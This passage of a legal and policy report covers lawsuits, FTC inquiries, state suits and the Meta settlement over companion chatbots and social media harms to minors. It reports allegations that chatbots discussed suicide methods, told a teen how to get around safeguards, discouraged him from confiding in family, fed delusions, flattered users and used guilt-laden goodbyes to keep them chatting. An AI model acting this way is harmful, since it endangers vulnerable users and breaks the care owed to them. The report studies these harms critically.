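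Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the defense can usually point to several. Setzer had a diagnosed mood disorder, was struggling at school, and had lost his phone days earlier. The plaintiff could answer that heavy use of the app had caused much of this. Without a trial, nobody can say whether a jury would have found that the app made his illness worse or that the illness would have run the same course anyway.

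OpenAI set out the defense view most clearly in its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint. Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. OpenAI argued that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use. It attributed his death at least partly to his misuse of the product. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him how to get past the safeguards, discussed suicide methods with him, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If both accounts are accurate, a jury would have to decide how much weight to give the referrals when ChatGPT also undermined them.

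Neither side can settle the question of causation with statistics. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT. If users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, roughly 20,000 of them would die that way each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A death that followed long conversations with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the chatbot caused it.

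The chat log is much better evidence, because few product cases include a complete, dated record of what the product did in the victim's last hours. A log can show a person hesitating and the chatbot's replies encouraging them to go ahead. It can't show what the person would have done with a safer chatbot, or with none, so experts for both sides would have to argue about that from medical records, earlier crises and the testimony of family and friends. A jury that finds the chatbot was one of several causes can still hold the company liable, although in many states it would then reduce the damages to reflect the fault of others.

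### Who has to answer for the chatbot

Every business that helped bring a defective product to market can be strictly liable, which usually means the manufacturer, distributor and seller. A component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that caused the product's defect. Many companion apps run on another company's language model, so this rule could matter to much of the industry.

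Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies. The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 to start Character Technologies, which later bought computing services from Google. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehired both men.

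Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and had only invested in the company and sold it services. Conway agreed that supplying publicly available research on similar technology would not make Google a component manufacturer. But Garcia had also alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialized computing. Conway found that these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google a component manufacturer.

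Conway also let a claim for aiding and abetting go forward, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. She inferred possible knowledge from warnings by Google's researchers, who had worried that people would read too much meaning into a model's text. The legal scholar Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problem after it decided not to launch the model. Being concerned about a research model in 2021 is also different from knowing that another company's app was dangerous in 2024. The ruling suggests that companies that license models face less risk when they sell a generic service to everyone than when they provide close, customized support for a particular companion app.

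The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway did not decide the question and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on it.

### How Garcia ended

Most of Garcia's case survived the May 2025 ruling. Besides the claims already described, Conway allowed a claim under a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16, and a claim for unjust enrichment from Setzer's subscription fees and data. She also allowed a consumer protection claim, based partly on characters that insisted they were real people. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Such claims in Florida typically require offensive physical contact, and the conduct was directed at Setzer while his mother was not present.

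In July 2025 the judge denied a motion to certify the ruling for an immediate appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled similar suits at the same time. The parties did not publish the terms.

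The settlement spared Garcia a trial over her son's last months, but it meant that no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused his death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Later plaintiffs can cite Conway's ruling as persuasive authority, but other judges don't have to follow it. The case also produced little that could be enforced as a limit on chatbot behavior. Character.AI had already withdrawn open-ended chat for minors in 2025, before it settled, and the ruling required the company only to answer the complaint.

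### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The next test of these claims is in California, where Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Seven more suits followed on a single day in November. In one, described in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. Other plaintiffs survived but say the chatbot fed their delusions.

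On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve of the cases. His order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also called JCCP 5431, recommended sending them all to San Francisco. Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared legal questions and evidence, so OpenAI does not face conflicting rulings in several counties and families do not each pay to obtain the same documents. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and has to prove its own injury.

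OpenAI supported coordination. Raine's father opposed it, as did the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT. One immediate drawback was that the coordination order froze all twelve cases until a new judge took over. Until then, nobody could proceed with challenges to the pleadings, in which a company argues that a claim should fail even if every alleged fact is true.

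The proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics, and helped his son schedule posts to appear after his death.

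The Focal describes the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as still open. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, also describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The San Francisco cases have therefore not yet established that a chatbot is a product in California. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims would probably fail, and the families would have to rely on negligence and the state's unfair competition law.

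A federal court will consider some of the same questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed Adams, also killed himself, and his estate sued OpenAI separately in December 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because the bank's case over Adams's death was already before the state court.

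Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit on April 13, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Federal judges may step aside for a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve this one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasons at length. He distinguished whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm his mother from whether it encouraged him to harm himself. A company might also have known about one of those risks and not the other, which matters for failure to warn. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death. His refusal means that a state judge and a federal judge may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot and the same man.

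### The Los Angeles verdict on addictive design

No American jury had decided a design claim like Garcia's by March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury reached a verdict in a social media case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers challenged features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million to punish the two companies.

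In 2023 the trial judge ruled that the plaintiffs in these cases could not use strict product liability but let their negligence claims proceed, so the verdict does not support the argument that software is a product. It shows that a plaintiff can lose that argument and still persuade a jury that a company designed its service carelessly. It also shows that a jury can blame design features for psychological harm even when, as the defense stressed, the plaintiff had other troubles in her life.

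A chatbot case would differ in ways that help each side. A companion chatbot generates the harmful words itself, so the company can't blame other users for them. But the Los Angeles jury did not have to decide what caused a suicide, and it could consider years of research and internal documents on social media, while the record on companion chatbots is much shorter.

Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google said it would appeal. One jury's decision does not bind other juries, and about $6 million would not change the plans of companies this size. The pressure on them comes from the thousands of similar claims. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 came out of separate cases.

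### The limits that plaintiffs ask for

Most of the money in these suits would compensate families, but several complaints also ask a judge to order changes to the product. Raine's parents made the most detailed request. They want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors and provide parental controls. They also want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods, to refuse questions about methods in a way that users can't get around, and to alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Finally, they ask for warnings about psychological dependence and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

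The petition to coordinate the San Francisco cases also lists features that the plaintiffs consider defective. Each objection implies an unstated limit on chatbot behavior.

| Alleged defect in ChatGPT | Limit that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Memory that stores intimate details across conversations | No lasting memory of a minor's emotional disclosures |
| Mannerisms that imitate human empathy | No claims to have feelings or to be human |
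| Heightened flattery that mirrors the user's emotions | No endorsement of delusions or suicidal plans |
| Pressure to keep the conversation going | No prompts to continue after the user has finished |
| Availability around the clock in place of other people | Breaks, and referral to people the user knows |

Some of these limits are ready to use, such as a ban on prompts that keep a finished conversation going. Others need much more work before anyone could check them. "No endorsement of delusions" requires the chatbot to recognize a delusion, which is hard when the user describes something unusual that might be true. The automatic cutoff is easy to test but, as the worked example shows, might hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. A lawsuit is a poor way to decide whether to require the cutoff, because the court hears from one family and one company but not from the users who would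 lose a helpful conversation.

A jury that finds a design defective awards money but does not tell the company what to build instead. Requirements to change conduct come from a judge, often under an unfair competition statute, or from a settlement. They can come quickly when the danger is immediate and the remedy is narrow. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked after his former girlfriend, who had sued the week before, said that ChatGPT was fueling his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). A judge would want far more evidence before ordering a company to redesign a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people.

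### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products or services. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design or failure to warn. Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could all sue. A business that uses another company's system would be liable mainly if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

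Garcia (2025) had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee earlier that month and described chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids." The bill would remove the argument OpenAI relies on in San Francisco and give families in every state the same starting point. Families would still have to prove that a defect caused the injury, which is the hardest part of a suicide case.

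The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and someone else would have to replace Durbin as a sponsor because he did not seek reelection in 2026.

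## Consumer protection cases and the design rules they produce

A consumer protection agency can often win a case without proving that anyone was hurt, while a family that sues over a suicide has to prove what caused it. This is because the agency enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The federal ban is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces in most industries. Every state has a similar law, which its attorney general enforces.

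### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive too. When a company aims a practice at children, the FTC asks how an ordinary child would understand it. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

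Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, but emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't enough.

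#### A false claim of safety

Suppose an app store listing calls a companion chatbot "safe for ages 13 and up," but the company's own tests show that the chatbot explains suicide methods in one in twenty long conversations. The claim is likely to mislead, because a reasonable parent would assume the company had grounds for it. It is also material, because parents rely on such claims when deciding what a child may download. The FTC could prove its case with the listing and the test results.

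A deception case is strongest when the company has made a specific claim, such as an age rating or a promise that a filter will block sexual content. Vague claims are easier to defend. Courts treat a slogan such as "we care deeply about safety" as ordinary sales talk, and "we have built protections for teenagers" can be true even if the product is dangerous.

#### A manipulative goodbye

A chatbot might answer a user's goodnight with "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, adults who got this kind of reply stayed 82 seconds longer on average than those who got a neutral goodbye.

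The FTC would first have to show substantial injury, which in its cases usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. An extra minute of chat is neither, although users would lose nearly 23,000 hours a day if a service sent a million such replies daily with the same effect. The claim would be much stronger if the replies led users to a paywall, or if company records showed 14-year-olds staying up past midnight on school nights.

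On the second condition, the company would argue that anyone can close the app. The FTC could answer that the reply interferes with that choice, since most participants who kept chatting said again that they wanted to leave. Children are probably less able to resist. The FTC also has the stronger argument on the third condition. Some users may enjoy a dramatic farewell, but a chatbot can offer companionship without one, as the wellness app Flourish did in the same research. So the case would depend mainly on proving injury.

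Deception is a poor substitute here because it wouldn't cover the tactic that kept people longest. A message such as "I want to say one more thing" isn't false if the chatbot then says one more thing. A reply such as "I'll be so lonely without you" implies that the software has feelings, and a court might find that this misleads a child, although an adult who knows it is a machine would have a weaker claim.

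The FTC has used its unfairness authority against a design that caused children non-financial harm. In 2022 it alleged that Epic Games acted unfairly by turning on live voice and text chat with strangers by default in *Fortnite*, which exposed children and teenagers to threats and harassment. Epic settled under an order requiring it to keep chat off by default for young players. No court ruled on the FTC's theory, so a chatbot company could still contest it.

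#### Why deception is easier to prove

In a deception case, the enforcer compares what a company told the public with what it knew or could support. The enforcer doesn't need medical experts, a weighing of costs and benefits, or proof that a chatbot caused a particular death. However, the company can end the deception by deleting the claim. If it stops calling the chatbot safe in its listing, the chatbot may still discuss suicide methods. An unfairness case is harder to win, but it challenges what the chatbot does.

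The FTC also has limited power to punish. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but once it has an order against the company, it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. It can seek fines for a first violation of some specific rules, including those based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13.

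### The FTC's companion chatbot inquiry

FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for a market study of companion bots and children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The FTC (2025) began one that September, voting 3 to 0 to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

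The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce their age limits, and use what people tell their chatbots. Outsiders can rarely find this out.

The agency made these demands under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The agency can use the findings in a later case, but the study itself doesn't limit what a chatbot may do.

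A newer FTC investigation could lead to enforcement, though companion chatbots may not be its main concern. At the end of September 2026, officials confirmed to CBS and ABC that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, then reported for Axios that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an Axios source (summarized in Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). The FTC could use the marketing and incident records to compare the companies' claims with what they knew. It had not publicly accused either company of breaking the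 law.

### State suits against chatbot companies

States have moved faster than the FTC, and many of their laws allow fines for a first violation. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026, alleging that Character.AI's human-like design and weak safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm, in violation of the state's consumer protection and privacy laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. In 2025, Texas opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta misleadingly marketed their chatbots as mental health tools.

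Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land lists ten counts. Five are under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, including one based on violations of COPPA. The other five are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. Only the defective design and failure to warn counts depend on ChatGPT being a product.

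Florida also asks the court to declare OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a digital rights group. The state wants the court to ban OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, and to order the company to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

The eight suits filed on October 14, 2026 rely more heavily on consumer protection law. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states used the same outside lawyers and that large passages of the suits are identical. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

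The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to flatter users and imitate human emotion to make them dependent, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists the laws that four of the states invoke.

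| State | Laws invoked | Claim or emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Consumer protection law | ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents |
| Arkansas | Consumer protection law | Misleading statements about safety |
| Idaho | Consumer protection law | Misleading statements about safety |
| Iowa | Consumer Fraud Act | Missing warnings and restrictions for minors, with a separate count about testing autonomous agents |
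| Kansas | Consumer Protection Act | Harm to children and deception of parents |
| Montana | Consumer protection and privacy law | Collection of data, particularly from minors |
| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | Deception about safety, combined with a design code claim |
| West Virginia | Consumer protection laws | Missing age verification and safeguards |

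The legal routes overlap because an attorney general can enforce a design code and a ban on deception in the same case, as in Nebraska's suit.

The states' evidence of deception is uneven. They object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app, which a parent might well rely on. They also allege that OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Even if that is true, it is harder to argue that the pledge affected a parent's decision to let a child use ChatGPT. At the announcement, West Virginia's attorney general said that ChatGPT has no guardrails for conversations about suicide. That can't be literally right, since the chatbot does refer some users to help. The complaints make the more defensible claim that some safeguards are easy to get around.

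OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders, and that it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It told the Associated Press that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But an average doesn't show how long the heaviest users spend on ChatGPT, and a teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it.

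The states seek penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. That request goes far beyond consumer protection for chatbot users, and a judge may be reluctant to grant it.

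More states could follow. New York and California are leading a separate multistate investigation, and New York has subpoenaed OpenAI for information about how it engages and retains users and how it deals with minors and older people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

### What New Mexico won from Meta

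The litigation against Meta shows how much a consumer protection case can produce, although it concerned social media, mainly Facebook and Instagram, rather than companion chatbots.

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. In 2026, a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta, the equivalent of 75,000 violations at that rate. Because the penalty grows with the number of violations, a state can win a large sum without proving that each affected child was injured.

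In August 2026 a New Mexico court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people, this time under the state's public nuisance claim. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as public health. States have made similar claims against opioid makers. The remedy is abatement, which means paying to clean up the problem or stopping the conduct that causes it. The two sums total $942 million, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports as the amount this legal strategy had won from Meta.

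Neither sum determines how Meta must design its product, but the company agreed to a long list of design rules in a settlement with other states that same month.

### The Meta settlement

Attorneys general began investigating Meta after newspapers reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers. In 2023 they sued, accusing it of misleading the public about risks, designing features that drove compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial, because the parties still disputed facts about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its youngest users.

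The trial began in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting their claims first. Meta settled the case on August 26. The agreement covers the District of Columbia, three territories and every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

#### The money and the limits

Meta will pay the states about $12 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. The guaranteed $12 billion averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. States can use the money for purposes such as youth mental health and after-school programs.

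The limits on the product are more relevant to chatbots. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists two defaults for users under 18, a daily limit and a night block. Only a parent can lift either one, and both become stricter if rivals agree to similar terms.

| Term | Initially | If rivals adopt similar terms |
|---|---|---|
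| Daily limit for Facebook and Instagram combined | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's total payments | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Meta must also silence notifications to minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. It must hide the number of likes, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed without algorithmic personalization. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. The settlement also prohibits Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features.

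Meta has a year to introduce age assurance that separates children under 13, teenagers and adults, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The system must also meet set accuracy thresholds. Without them, Meta could comply by installing a system that failed to identify most minors.

#### The auditor and the court

The states and Meta must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, except legally privileged material. The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorney general offices from both parties. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The full reports are confidential, but according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, the public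 will get summaries.

The settlement takes effect through a consent judgment. If Meta breaks its promises, the states can return to court and show, for instance, that it let 15-year-olds scroll at 2 a.m. without a parent's permission. They don't have to prove that late-night scrolling is harmful or that allowing it is an unfair practice. Most of the obligations last ten years. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement.

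Teenagers and parents can't sue Meta for violating the judgment, but the judgment doesn't stop individuals or school districts from pursuing their own claims over harm. It also doesn't set a legal standard of care outside the participating states.

#### The clause about rivals

A company that limits teenagers' time on its apps may lose them to a competitor. The settlement therefore makes the stricter limits and about $5.3 billion of Meta's payments conditional on its rivals adopting similar time limits, night blocks and age assurance, and making payments of their own. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that YouTube and TikTok would split about $5.3 billion, while Calvert writes that each would pay that much. Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap among the rivals.

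Rivals can take on the design obligations by settling with the states, coming under a law that imposes equivalent duties, or complying voluntarily with verification. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue the other companies. Meta has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to join, which would reduce its competitive disadvantage, but it would save $5.3 billion if they refused.

The stricter terms can also lapse if a new app draws teenagers away from the existing platforms. The app must work in a similar way to those platforms, have at least 5 million teenage users, and hold them for at least 30 minutes a day over four consecutive months. A companion chatbot could reach those numbers but would probably not qualify, because talking to a character is quite different from scrolling through other people's posts. Teenagers could therefore move from social media to chatbots without causing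 the stricter terms to lapse.

### Criticism of the settlement

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement leaves significant problems unsolved. He wants Meta to be required to reduce harm, with an independent party measuring what young people experience. His criticism is fair for most of the terms. Meta could enforce the night block perfectly and still do little for a teenager who gets cruel messages at 4 p.m. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, replies that the auditor is meant to check whether the protections work. But a finding that a measure doesn't work matters less if Meta can decline most of the auditor's recommendations.

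Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of online platforms, welcomed the independent check but objected to the secrecy of the reports. Parents won't see the data they need to judge the platforms. Companies have some reason to keep audits private, since a detailed account of how a safeguard fails could help people evade it. Publishing failure rates without the methods would address much of that concern.

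Meetali Jain, whose organization Tech Justice Law represents families suing OpenAI, argues that the settlement relies too much on parents and too little on changing the design. Her criticism holds for the supervision tools, which do nothing for a child whose parents never open them, but less so for the time limit and the night block, which apply unless a parent acts. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, which is a clearer gap.

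Other critics think the settlement goes too far. Calvert records objections that stronger age checks threaten privacy and anonymity, that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them, and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation." The last objection is that a dominant company and the states have negotiated rules for a whole industry without a legislature. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for 15 years before becoming a whistleblower, also thinks the clause about rivals could give Meta leverage over them, but agrees that the industry needs a common standard. The privacy objection would be stronger for chatbots because conversations with them are so intimate.

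### What would carry over to chatbots

The published terms of the Meta settlement apply to Facebook and Instagram and set no rules for what a companion chatbot may say. A state seeking a similar judgment against a chatbot maker could still reuse some of the terms almost unchanged. The ban on misleading safety claims and the requirement for age assurance with accuracy thresholds would fit any company. The rule on notifications could stop a chatbot character from sending a child messages such as "I miss you" during class or at midnight.

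An auditor would be even more useful for companion chatbots than for social media, because outsiders can't see users' conversations. The auditor could run test accounts and compare the results with the company's own measurements. But reading real chats would expose confessions and sexual fantasies, so a judgment against a chatbot company would need strict rules on sampling chats and removing users' identities.

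Time limits would fit less well. If OpenAI is right that the average teenager on ChatGPT uses it for under 15 minutes a day, a two-hour cap would not affect that teenager. It might help the minority who spend whole evenings in role-play. But a time limit or night block would need an exception for teenagers in crisis, who may have nobody else to talk to at 3 a.m.

The Meta terms do not cover behaviors specific to companion chatbots, such as romantic role-play with minors, encouragement of suicide, or guilt-tripping at the end of a chat. The states would have to negotiate those limits from scratch. One model could be Meta's duty to answer 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours, a performance target an auditor can check. A chatbot company could accept a cap on manipulative responses to goodbyes, with the auditor choosing the test phrases.

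It is uncertain how soon the states could get such terms. Meta settled about three years after the states sued, and only after judges had rejected its attempts to end the case. By then it was on trial, with four of the states seeking roughly $200 billion. The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage and involve fewer states. King still thinks AI companies won't get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to protect children.

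A strong judgment would still bind only the company that signed it. If OpenAI agreed to stop ChatGPT from pressuring minors to stay in a conversation, PolyBuzz and Chai could continue to do so. OpenAI itself makes a version of this argument when it calls for industry-wide policies. The states could add a clause about rivals, as they did with Meta, but there are many more companion apps than major social networks, and a small foreign developer has little reason to join.

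## The UK Children's Code and the laws added to it

The UK Children's Code applies to every online service that children in the UK are likely to use, so the regulator doesn't have to negotiate separate rules with each company. However, it governs how services use children's personal data, and a chatbot can harm a child without misusing that data. In 2026 Parliament gave ministers powers to regulate chatbots more directly, but by early December ministers had not used them to limit what a companion chatbot may do.

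### The law behind the Code

Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner to write the Code, which took full effect in September 2021. The commissioner's office, the ICO, enforces it. Its 15 standards explain how companies should apply the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law, to users under 18. They cover apps, games, social networks and connected toys, including free services funded by advertising. Foreign companies must comply if they offer their service to people in the UK.

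A companion app can't avoid the Code by declaring itself adults-only. Since 2022 the ICO has held that the Code covers an adult service if a significant number of children are likely to use it. Services that specifically provide counseling are exempt, but general wellbeing apps are not, so a companion app advertised as good for mental health would probably still have to comply.

Breaking one of the Code's standards isn't automatically unlawful. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account where it is relevant, but a company is liable only if it has broken data protection law. A company that ignores a standard therefore needs to show that it met its legal duties in some other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the Code's legal basis by adding children's need for extra protection to the UK GDPR's rules on design.

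The ICO can demand documents from a company, audit it, order it to change or stop a use of data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is about half that for some breaches, including failure to carry out a proper impact assessment. People can also sue over a breach for compensation, including for distress.

### Applying the Code to a companion chatbot

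Suppose a 14-year-old talks to an AI companion most evenings. She has told it about her parents' divorce, her panic attacks and a girl she likes. The app saves these details as memories, uses them to make its character more appealing, and sends her notifications when she tends to feel lonely. Eight of the code's standards are relevant to this service.

| Standard | What the operator must do | Evidence an inspector could ask for |
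|---|---|---|
| Best interests of the child | Put her welfare ahead of the time she spends in the app | Design decisions and the targets set for product teams |
| Impact assessment | Assess the risks to teenagers before launch, including compulsive use, and reduce them | The dated assessment and proof that the company acted on it |
| Age-appropriate application | Establish her age with enough certainty for the risks, or protect every user as a child | Error rates of the age check |
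| Detrimental use of data | Stop using her data in ways that harm her wellbeing, such as timing messages to her low moods | Notification rules and experiments on keeping users engaged |
| Default settings | Start her account on the most private settings | A test account registered to a 14-year-old |
| Data minimization | Keep only what the features she has chosen need | A list of what the app stores, why and for how long |
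| Profiling | Turn off predictions about her mood or interests unless there is a compelling reason for them | The predictions attached to her account and their uses |
| Nudge techniques | Stop encouraging her to share unnecessary data or weaken her privacy settings | Sign-up screens, chat logs and the character's standing instructions |

The operator would probably resist limits on memory the most, because a chatbot that lost each day's conversation, including what the child said about the divorce, would be a poor companion. The Code permits data collection for a feature that a child is actively and knowingly using. The operator could reasonably comply by leaving long-term memory off until the child turns it on, and by letting her see and delete what the app has saved. The San Francisco complaints against OpenAI imply a stricter limit, a ban on lasting memory of a minor's emotional disclosures.

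Information about her panic attacks and sexual orientation gets extra protection under the UK GDPR, and the operator would probably need her explicit consent to use it. The UK's age of digital consent is 13, so a 14-year-old can give that consent without a parent. Even with her consent, the operator still has to consider her best interests and use her data fairly.

The ban on profiling has exceptions. Predicting that a child may be suicidal is a form of profiling, and the child's safety is a compelling reason to do it. The operator would have to keep that prediction separate from its marketing.

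### Harmful words that involve no misuse of data

The nudge standard applies only to nudges that lead children to give up personal data or weaken their privacy settings. It would cover a character that coaxes the girl into revealing her school or making her profile public, but not one that answers her goodnight with "I'll be so lonely without you."

The standard on detrimental use is more helpful. If the app searches a child's saved memories and replies, "You told me everyone leaves, and now you're leaving me," it is using her personal data to keep her in the conversation. An inspector could object to that, but the objection would be much weaker if the app sent every user the same stock plea.

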